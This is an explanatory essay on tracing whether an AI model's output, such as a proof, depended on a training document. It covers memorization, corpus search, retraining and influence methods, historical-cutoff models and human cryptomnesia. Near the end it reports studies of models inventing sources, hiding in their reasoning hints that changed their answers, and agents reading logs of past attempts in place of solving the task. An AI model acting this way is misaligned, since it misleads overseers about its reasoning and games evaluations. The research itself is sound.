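Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model reproduces text it hasn't memorized. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens in 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions would have happened without memorization.

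These rates give a likelihood ratio for whether a passage was in the training data. A correct 10-token continuation multiplies the odds by about 4. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for newer ones, a ratio of about 18. The real ratio is probably much higher, because the only match among the newer passages turned out to be text that the model had been trained on. A failed 50-token test barely changes the odds, because it happens with 99.26% of training passages and 99.96% of newer ones.

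Prompts tuned to produce a particular sentence are even less informative. Cooper and colleagues used a published tuning method to get Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. The same method also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Comparing training text with unseen text answers Morris and colleagues' objection to such prompts, because a prompt that can force out any text will raise the rates for both.

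The same comparison can reveal memorization even when the model is very unlikely to output the passage. For individual books, Cooper and colleagues compared the text with a newer book by the same author. After they removed quotations of older works such as Poe's "The Raven", Llama 3.1 70B assigned no unseen passage in the newer books a probability above 10<sup>−21</sup>. By this standard, the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, though only 12.3% would be likely to appear within 100,000 attempts. The 0.1% threshold in the 2025 study was therefore very cautious.

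A fair comparison for the 1987 paper would need a paper by the same author, on a similar subject, that the model cannot have seen. If the author has stopped publishing, the mathematician would have to use someone else's paper, and a difference in probability might then reflect writing style.

### Searching the whole corpus

Extraction starts from a suspected source. Starting from the output instead requires searching everything the model trained on, which is possible for OLMo because the Allen Institute publishes its training data.

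The search uses infini-gram, a search engine for very large bodies of text. It keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the section it has to search. For a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on infini-gram to trace an answer to its training text while the user waits. From each position in the answer, it finds the longest stretch of text that also appears word for word in the model's 3.2 billion training documents. It drops stretches that lie inside longer ones and keeps the most distinctive, which are those whose token frequencies have the lowest product. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely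 they match the prompt and the answer. Tracing an average answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

In one example, OLMo correctly solved a competition problem in combinatorics. Its line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears verbatim in the model's post-training data, but nearly everyone who solves the problem would write that line. In another example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that contained the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found them in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo also says them in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction and the model's story may have a common source.

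Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, is less careful and describes the method as enabling "attribution of memorised content". Its example is a short biography of Celine Dion, and one of the matching stretches gives her date of birth, which any correct biography would include.

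Coincidental matches are common because the corpus is so large. A phrase that writers happen to use once per billion tokens will appear about 4,600 times in 4.6 trillion tokens. A match of fifty distinctive words is still excellent evidence that the model learned them from somewhere, but a match of eight words, or of one standard step in a proof, shows only that the training data contained it. To find out whether the output depended on a particular document, researchers need to compare the model with one trained without that document.

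### Novelty scores

Researchers also use these searches to measure how new a model's text is overall. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, calculated the share of word sequences of each length that do not appear in the training data. They used Rusty-DAWG, their search tool based on methods from genome indexing, to compare text from Pythia 12B with the 334 billion tokens it had trained on.

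Merrill and colleagues first measured how often people repeat existing text, using Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was collected. They did not use the documents that the corpus's creators had held out of training, because the web is full of duplicates and 25% of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. In the newer human text, 98% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 93% in Pythia's text. Pythia's text had a higher share of new token pairs, at 8% compared with 5% in the human text.

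Many of Pythia's longer repeats were software licenses and standard code. Larger models repeated more, and so did models set to choose words less randomly. At a fairly low randomness setting, only 71% of ten-token sequences were new. Because changing this setting can make the same model look much more or less original, these scores are hard to interpret as a measure of its ability to produce new ideas.

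The Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combines the results for different lengths into one number:

$$\text{Creativity Index}(x)=\sum_{n\ge L}\text{uniq}(x,n)$$

Here uniq(*x*, *n*) is the share of words in text *x* that are not part of any sequence of *n* or more words found on the web, and *L* is the shortest sequence length that counts. Professional authors and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than older models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. In novel writing, the gap was 52.2% for exact matches alone and 102.5% when close paraphrases were included. Some of the models' longer phrases were new in wording but not in content.

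A low score does not mean that a model copied, because writing with many stock phrases will match a lot of text on the web even if the writer never read those pages.

A high novelty score doesn't prove that an idea is good either. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers judged expressions in stories by people and models. About 91% of the most statistically novel expressions did not strike them as creative. One of these, from GPT-5, described a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". The writers admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which is made of very ordinary word sequences.

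### Paraphrase, translation and closed data

Even small changes can hide a copy from an exact search. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that an early Llama model produces the exact continuation of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* 14% of the time. Counting two slightly different versions as well raises the figure to 36%. When they allowed for such variations in Wikipedia text, the share of passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

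A programmer can easily disguise copied code by renaming every variable, which doesn't change what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which renaming stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first for all but short pieces of code. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving fragments that many files shared. The remainder trick would be just as hard to find if the model used different letters from the 1987 paper.

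Translation removes the shared words altogether. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little overlap with the training data in any of them. Of the words that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its final decision. The low overlap makes wholesale copying of passages unlikely, but the model could have learned an argument from an English page and given it in another language without the search finding a match.

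Some newer tools search by meaning. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, turned every chunk of the small SmolLM models' training corpus into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each output, they retrieved the 100 closest chunks, compared them in more detail and divided the similarity by the level typical of new human writing. They found that the models drew on training text over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested. But when the models continued a document written by a person, their text was about as close to the training data as new human writing was.

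Such a search could find a paraphrase of the 1987 paper, but it would probably also return hundreds of other papers about networks. It mostly matches texts by subject, and two proofs of the same theorem have the same subject whether or not they share a trick. Someone who understands the mathematics still has to read the candidates, and a search for paraphrased research ideas also needs an expert reader.

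The mathematician can't run any of these searches if she used a commercial model whose developer keeps the training data private. She could search the public web instead, but it lacks some of the training data and includes pages that the model never saw. She could also prompt the model to continue a passage from the 1987 paper. Commercial services often don't reveal the probability of each token, so she might learn only whether the model reproduced the passage in her attempts. If it did, that would be good evidence that it had memorized the paper's wording. But even if it didn't, it could still have learned the trick from the paper without retaining the wording.

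## Experiments that remove the source

The most direct way to find out whether the model's proof depended on the 1987 paper is to train the same model again without the paper and give it the same problem. Suppose the original model uses the remainder trick in 30 of 100 attempts and the retrained one uses it in 6. The independent rate, which the worked example had to assume, is then 6%. At least 24 of the original model's 30 uses would not have occurred without the paper, so if one of its proofs contains the trick, the probability that the proof depended on the paper is at least 80%. If both models used the trick 30 times, the paper made no difference, however closely the model's argument resembles the paper's.

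Researchers have mostly run source-removal tests on passages of text. Ideas are harder to remove because they can also appear in documents that share no wording with the source.

### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the comparison into a measure. For a document *x*, a training procedure *A* and random subsets *S* of the training data, counterfactual memorization is

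$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

*A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*. *M* is the share of the document's tokens that this model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. The score is the average *M* for models trained with the document minus the average for models trained without it. If the averages are 90% and 35%, the score is 0.55.

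Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 of the models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. A single pair of models would not have been enough, because chance differences between two training runs are usually much larger than the effect of one document, and training a separate pair for every document would have taken a great deal of computation. Document rankings from separate groups of models agreed closely once each group had about 96 models.

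In a collection of news articles, an old press report in capital letters scored 0.65, while an article about new stock options scored 0.04. The website that published the stock options article had used the same template for many companies, so models could predict the article without being trained on it.

Repetition therefore lowers this score, although it makes a text easier to extract. Suppose ten other copies of a document exist and any one of them is enough for a model to learn it. Of the models trained without the first copy, only about 6% (0.75<sup>10</sup>) also lack the other ten, so the document's score is about 6% of what it would be if it were unique. A score near zero for the 1987 paper could mean that the model had learned the trick from a survey article. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove the paper together with everything that repeats it.

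Researchers could also remove sources to test whether the trick came from the 1987 paper or from a common source, the 1960s textbook. They would train some models on both, some on only one, and some on neither. If models trained on only the textbook used the trick as often as models trained on both, the paper would have had no added effect on how often they used it.

Zhang and colleagues also used the 400 models to measure how much training on one document helps a model predict another. Training on a news story about Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on a nearly identical story from another website by 12 percentage points. For two differently written reports of the same turkey recall, the gain was less than 4 points. They suspect, but did not test, that in larger models a document could strongly affect the prediction of another that has the same meaning but different wording. The 1987 paper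 and the model's proof might be related in this way.

### Deleting passages and retraining

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted many passages at once. (This is Ken Ziyu Liu, not the Liu who worked on OLMoTrace.) Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
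2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the 151,598 cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly.
3. They deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left.
5. They tested whether the new model could still complete the deleted passages.

It completed about 40% of them. Many came from web pages built on a template. One contained questions about the origin and crest of the Irish McSweeney family, and the same website had the same questions about other surnames. Liu and colleagues searched for near-copies of a random sample of the surviving passages and found some for each one.

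They then deleted from the training data any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target passage. The models still reproduced about 1% of the passages, many of which followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had recreated a passage through what they would call creative generalization, though their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters.

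If an output still appears after researchers remove its source, that is good evidence of independent convergence only if the removal was thorough. Most of the outputs that survived exact deletion here probably depended on near-copies. When an output disappears, the evidence for dependence is stronger, but a thorough removal can also damage the model. The five-token filter deleted about 31% of all the training text, so a fair comparison would need another model that had lost the same amount of unrelated text.

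### Learning a text that is not in the data

Liu and colleagues also tried the converse, teaching a model a text without ever showing it a long piece of it. They chose passages of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each passage and briefly trained existing models on them.

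One kind of damage replaced some tokens with random ones, at different positions in each version. No version contained a long run of the original passage, but together they contained all of it. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the passage word for word when half the tokens in each version were random. Randomly switching letters between capitals and lower case, which changes the tokens because software splits "ThIs" differently from "this", also usually worked. Cutting the passage into 25-token chunks surrounded by random tokens mostly failed.

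Developers often decide whether a text was in their training data by looking for shared runs of words or characters. Llama 3's developers looked for matches of eight tokens, and GPT-4's for matches of 50 characters. Requiring a long run misses damaged copies, even though a model can recover the text from several of them, while requiring a short one matches unrelated documents that share common phrases. Liu and colleagues conclude that no choice of length would solve this, because the method ignores what information went into the training data.

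This matters when a developer says a source was not in the training data. A synthetic exercise based on the 1987 paper might share no long phrase with it and still teach the trick. But the result weakens extraction tests less than it may seem to, because Liu and colleagues built the damaged versions on purpose and failed to get the same effect from ordinary text.

### Planted strings

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown near-copies by inventing the source themselves. They insert a random string, called a canary, into the training data and later check whether the model can complete it. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) lists this as an established way to study memorization.

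Suppose the planted sentence is "The code for the north gate is" followed by twelve random digits. A model that never saw it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing the digits. Researchers therefore know the chance of a match without the source and don't have to train a second model to measure it. They can also plant one string once and another a hundred times to see how much repetition a model needs to reproduce a string.

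A canary measures how readily a model memorizes text that it cannot work out, so it is a poor guide to whether the model copies ideas. A good solver might find the remainder trick unaided. An author could make copying easier to detect by planting an arbitrary choice inside a real proof. If any constant above 40 would work, she could draw one at random, up to a million, and keep a dated record of the draw. A later proof with the same constant would almost certainly derive from hers, directly or through somebody else's work. But a model that learned from her proof could easily pick another constant, so a different constant would be little evidence that the model worked independently.

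### Estimating removal without retraining

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a document had counted slightly more or less in training, without training the model again. The usual formula is

$$I(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

θ stands for the model's weights and *L* for its error in predicting document *x*. The gradient of *L* determines the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. *f* is the log-probability of the answer under study, and its gradient gives the direction that makes the answer more likely. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error on the training data as a whole rises as the weights move in each direction. A document has a high score if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely and raises that overall error only a little.

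For a model with billions of parameters, *H* has far too many entries to calculate, so researchers approximate it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For each model, they scored 5 million pieces of pretraining text for influence on its answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

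| Share of questions whose answer appears in the 500 most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps but did not rank in the top 500. Documents that explained a method did rank highly. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. Individual documents usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones.

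Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned and applied procedures rather than looking up answers. That is reasonable for slopes, but it does not settle the origin of a proof, because a model that learned the remainder trick from the 1987 paper and used it on a new problem would also be applying a procedure. Many documents explain how to calculate a slope, so no single one is likely to matter much, whereas the remainder trick may appear in only one.

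The 5 million pieces were only a sample of the pretraining data, and the most influential documents may have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could rely on rare documents for reasoning, but they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out data from later training. To check the scores, they removed the highest-scoring documents from a set of fine-tuning data and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports using the scores to pick out important groups of documents, but it doesn't prove that one document caused one answer.

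### Unlearning a theorem

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a test for ideas in which researchers would remove a known theorem, along with whatever leads to it, from a trained model and then ask the model to prove the theorem again. Removing particular knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. One method is to train the model further so that the target text becomes less likely.

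The material to be removed, which Yang calls the theorem's "forget-closure", includes every statement and proof of the theorem, paraphrases, lemmas that imply it and longer chains of reasoning that lead to it. After the unlearning, researchers would ask paraphrased questions, look for traces of the theorem in the model's internal activity and check whether a little retraining brings it back. The model would then receive permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker such as Lean would verify the result. Yang suggests a similar trial with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a longer text, where hidden test cases could check the result.

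The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Its hardest problem is deciding where the forget-closure ends. A theorem follows from the axioms, so a closure containing everything that implies the theorem would also contain the axioms, which the model is supposed to keep. Researchers therefore have to choose where to stop, and the result may depend on their choice. A model that loses the 1987 argument but keeps the general method of labeling links with numbers still has most of the answer, while one that also loses how remainders work has little chance of finding it.

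Yang holds that proving a theorem after unlearning it would show that a model can generate knowledge, and that failure would imply dependence on stored fragments. The second inference is weak because the unlearning may have damaged a skill that the proof needs. Yang would test for general damage with unrelated questions, but the damage is most likely in closely related mathematics. A better test would be to ask the altered model to prove a different theorem of similar difficulty in the same field. If it fails there too, its failure on the original theorem is uninformative.

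Apparent success at unlearning would also be open to doubt. Yang cites studies in which prompts or a little further training restored material that a model had supposedly forgotten. Unlearning is usually meant to imitate retraining without the source, and Liu and colleagues found that even retraining leaves near-copies for the model to learn from.

### Models with a historical cutoff

Choosing what to remove by date is simpler. A historical-cutoff model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. If the texts are dated correctly, this excludes any later discovery, along with every paraphrase, textbook account and passing mention of it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

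*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) takes up this question with talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The paper suggests other targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and a 1942 patent for photocopying. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. It also mentions the Einstein test, but neither team reports trying it.

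The closest result so far concerns computer programming. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models solved some problems, but every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, one of the models, talkie, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The prompt supplied nearly everything else in the decoder, but talkie presumably had no Python in its training data, so the change is some evidence that it understood how to reverse an operation.

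Today's historical models are much too weak to find general relativity. On a set of difficult grade-school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, where guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. If talkie failed to find general relativity, that would not show that a much more capable model would need to copy it.

More text would help, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion historical tokens, which they expect to be enough for a model similar in ability to the original ChatGPT. But poor transcription wastes much of the text. For the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

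Talkie and TypewriterLM were also trained mainly on English text. Much of the physics Einstein used was in German, and an important account of the mathematics, by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita, appeared in French in 1900. An English model would therefore lack some of Einstein's sources as well as his result.

The choice of cutoff year also affects how much is left to discover. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he predicted that gravity would bend starlight. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that already described gravity with curved geometry. A model trained on everything published through 1913 would mainly have to correct that draft, while a model with a 1906 cutoff would have to work out almost every step itself.

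### Leaks from after the cutoff

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. An earlier version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues list several ways later text may get in, including modern introductions or footnotes in old books and wrong dates in library records. They also found that newer transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts into historical text.

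Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of long-running series. These volumes passed the date filter because the library records gave the year each series began. The same error could ruin a relativity test. Einstein published a full account of the theory in 1916 in the German journal *Annalen der Physik*, which began in the eighteenth century, so the 1916 volume could pass the filter too.

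To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about historical events. By their strict standard, its best version answered correctly for 6.2% of events before the cutoff and 0.1% of the 1,168 events after it, which is about one event. The low score after the cutoff is less reassuring than it looks because the model also remembers little of what it was supposed to learn. If it recalls leaked events at the same 6.2% rate, one correct answer suggests that about sixteen events leaked.

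Another check measures a model's surprise at descriptions of events from different years. For TypewriterLM and similar models, surprise rises around the cutoff, while for a modern Llama model it stays roughly flat. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which introduces a Classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, reports that other models of older Chinese text also show more surprise at later events, whether or not their training text stops in 1840. One of them was trained on a collection that includes one of the test histories. Greater surprise may therefore reflect how little of a model's training text covers a period, and does not prove that none of it does. Neither check is likely to detect a single stray physics paper.

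Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a historical model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this inevitably affects talkie's behavior. An earlier version spoke in lists after this training. A grader trained on texts about relativity could also reward physics answers that lean towards the theory, even if the grader never states it. Luo and colleagues took TypewriterLM's example answers from historical passages and allowed almost no words from outside the passage, but Claude still wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples.

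Hindsight may bias a digital collection of old texts even if every text is correctly dated, because people often decided what to keep and scan knowing what came later. The collection may contain more of the work that proved important, and less of the work that misled people, than a physicist in 1911 would have encountered.

### Later knowledge in the prompt

Even if the training data contains no leaks, the person writing the prompt knows the answer and can give it away. Asking a model to explain Mercury's orbit by treating gravity as the geometry of space and time reveals the central idea. Mentioning only Mercury's orbit still singles out one useful clue from the many puzzles physicists had in 1911. Hindsight can also affect which answers are selected, since a researcher who reads thousands of them may find one that resembles general relativity by chance.

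Another test, which takes far fewer resources, leaves the source in the training data and disguises the problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. It is hard to know whether the disguise has worked.

In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a modern model had to decide which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, in the way that Einstein's relativity reinterpreted what Lorentz had explained with an aether. Its accuracy fell from 87% with the usual names to 48% with substitutes, where guessing would give 50%. Even with substitute names, the model chose correctly every time for relativity, because the expression (1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>−1/2</sup> is recognizable whatever its parts are called.

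The model's accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on two cases invented for the experiment, which it cannot have read about. The drop on historical cases therefore does not show that the model was only remembering history. Meaningful names evidently help a model understand a problem as well as recognize it. A model that fails a disguised puzzle may have failed to recognize it or failed to understand it.

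Researchers can also invent a world whose rules nobody has published. ARIA (2026), the British government's research funding agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules that the agents have to discover. In some early runs, agents could see logs of previous attempts and sometimes tried to read them instead of working out the rules. Worlds like these can show that a model can make discoveries, but not whether it did so in a particular proof.

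### Why frontier models rarely get these tests

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. One training run for a frontier model that used 200 billion parameters for each token and trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 37,000 times as much computation as the main model in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A single pair of models might not be enough, because training runs also differ by chance.

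Influence functions also take a lot of computation if the search has to cover all of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all of it for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they used a sample.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces the compute needed by putting many experiments into one training run. One of them repeated Liu and colleagues' deletion test on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with 1,000 memorized passages. Sharing a run works well for questions that researchers choose in advance. But a dispute over a proof usually begins after training has finished, when the paper can no longer be left out of the training data.

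Testing a small model instead would take less compute but could easily mislead. A small model might never find the remainder trick unless it had read about it, while a larger one could work it out. Finding that the small model depended on the 1987 paper would therefore be little evidence that the large one did.

Even a developer with enough money to retrain the model would struggle to decide what to remove. It would have to find every document that contains the trick, in any wording or language. If earlier models had written some of the training text, the developer would also have to check what those models had learned from the paper, and perhaps retrain them too. No developer is likely to do all this for a frontier model just to settle the origin of a two-page proof.

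## What people and models can say about where an idea came from

A much easier method is for the mathematician to ask the model where it got the remainder trick, or to ask her colleague if a colleague had written the proof. But experiments suggest that people and models often don't know where their ideas came from, so their answers may not settle the matter.

### Taking other people's ideas for one's own

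The standard experiment on cryptomnesia, or unconscious copying, dates from 1989. The psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of four people take turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals, until each person had named four of each. The participants then tried to write down only the items they had named themselves. Finally, they tried to think of four more items per category that nobody in the group had mentioned.

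*The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (The Marginalian, 2014) reports that 75% of participants included at least one item in the first list that somebody else had named, and 70% repeated at least one old item in the second. Only 8% repeated their own items by mistake, according to a *Wall Street Journal* excerpt from SMU, where Brown taught. Most of the repeated items came from other people, usually whoever had spoken just before.

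These figures count people rather than ideas, which makes the mistake look more common than it is. *The Eureka Error* (Preston and Wegner, 2007) puts the usual rate in such experiments at about 3–9% of ideas. If each of a participant's 16 answers has an 8% chance of being somebody else's, 74% of participants will make the mistake at least once. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) adds that Brown and Murphy required people to list as many items as they had originally named, so some may have filled the gaps with guesses or with items they knew were not theirs.

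Naming a sport is also very different from finding a proof. *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (Tenpenny et al., 1998) asked people to invent members of some categories and name real members of others. They repeated real items more often than chance would predict, but not invented ones, so cryptomnesia may be rare when people try to produce something truly original.

Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999) found in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* that people can copy a pattern without copying any single item. They showed students made-up words for familiar things, and all the words in a category followed the same arbitrary rules. For example, the words for fruit had one syllable and three letters, and ended in *d*. The students then had to make up their own words without using any feature of the examples. Their words still tended to follow the rules, even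 though the students could list the features they were supposed to avoid. Someone who had read the 1987 paper might similarly reuse the plan of its proof without repeating a line of it.

### What makes the mistake more likely

In a 1997 study, Marsh, Landau and Hicks asked small groups for ways to improve their university and reduce traffic accidents. A week later, about 20% of the ideas participants offered as new had come up in the first session. But when the experimenters showed them the old ideas and asked who had suggested each one, they claimed other people's ideas as their own in at most a few percent of cases. They often remembered enough to avoid the mistake but didn't use that memory while they were busy thinking of ideas. An author's denial of copying is therefore stronger evidence if the author has gone back to the earlier work and tried to remember where they had seen it, at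 least if the author has no reason to lie.

Working on an idea makes it feel like one's own. *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) describes experiments in which participants heard each other's ideas and then either pictured them or wrote down ways to improve them. Picturing an idea did not make people more likely to claim it later. Improving it once led to up to three times the usual number of false claims, and improving it twice led to up to 13 times. The effect persisted even when the experimenters paid people to avoid it. This is worrying for research, because a mathematician who hears a trick at a conference may spend months adapting it before publishing anything.

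Even irrelevant effort can lead people to claim someone else's solution as their own. Preston and Wegner had pairs of students take turns at anagrams while squeezing a handgrip whenever a red dot appeared. If a student squeezed during her partner's anagram and relaxed as the solution came up, she later claimed to have solved it 10.5% of the time. With other patterns of squeezing, the rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Squeezing and then relaxing resembles the feeling of struggling with a problem and then solving it.

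People also mistake their own ideas for someone else's. Hollins and colleagues asked participants to recall their partner's ideas as well as their own. Participants credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas, so vanity can't be the whole explanation.

### Memories without labels

Most researchers explain these results by source monitoring. According to *Monitoring what is real*, memories have no label that specifies where they came from, so people infer the origin from what the memory is like. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio. A memory seems to come from outside if it has a lot of sensory detail, and from oneself if it includes the work of thinking. In *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, Gingerich and Sullivan (2013) reviewed two decades of experiments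 and judged this the most plausible account of cryptomnesia.

It explains why people are more likely to mistake an idea for their own after improving it than after picturing it. Improving an idea leaves a memory of thinking, which is usually a sign that the idea was one's own, while picturing it leaves a different kind of memory.

A sincere denial is good evidence against deliberate copying but much weaker evidence against copying of any kind. George Harrison's denial, for example, may have been sincere, as the judge accepted, and still have been wrong. If everyone who worked independently denies copying, and half of those who copied have forgotten the source and deny it too, a denial halves the odds of copying, so a probability of 50% falls to 33%. If nine in ten have forgotten, it falls only to 47%. The laboratory rate of 3–9% can't be used as the share of copiers who forget, because it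 is the share of all the ideas people listed that belonged to somebody else, not the share of copied ideas whose source they had forgotten.

### Asking a model for its sources

A person may at least remember reading a paper, but training changes a model's weights without leaving a record of which document caused which change. When the mathematician asks where the remainder trick came from, the model generates a reply in the same way as any other text. It is likely to reply "I derived it from first principles" whether or not that is true.

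Models can also invent a source. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous image recognition paper that Karpathy had not written. When they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, it said it could not confidently name one.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to the model's internal activity, which they divided into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept. The features that push the model towards declining to answer are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to do this even though the model did not know the answer. When the researchers weakened the familiarity features, the model eventually declined.

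A model that recognizes the subject of the mathematician's proof may similarly name a plausible paper about networks. If it gave the correct author and title of the obscure 1987 paper without help, that would be good evidence that it had been exposed to the paper or to something that cites it. But it could have chosen the paper because the subject matched, so the citation would not show that the proof depended on it.

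### Hints that go unmentioned

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may reveal a source that the answer omits. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Their main result, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), was that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

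Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Models switched to that option in 10,276 cases. Young counted the hint as influential in these cases, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The reasoning did so in 70% of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

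| Hint | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

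An unacknowledged hint is much like an uncited source, because the hint supplies the answer and the model then writes an argument that appears to reach it some other way. The experiment is also a small source-removal test. Researchers compare the same model's answers with and without the hint, so they can tell that the hint mattered without relying on the model's account.

The comparison probably makes models look better at reporting their sources than they are. A model can refer directly to a hint in its prompt, but a paper from training is present only through its effect on the weights. Even a model that reported every hint might therefore be unable to report the paper.

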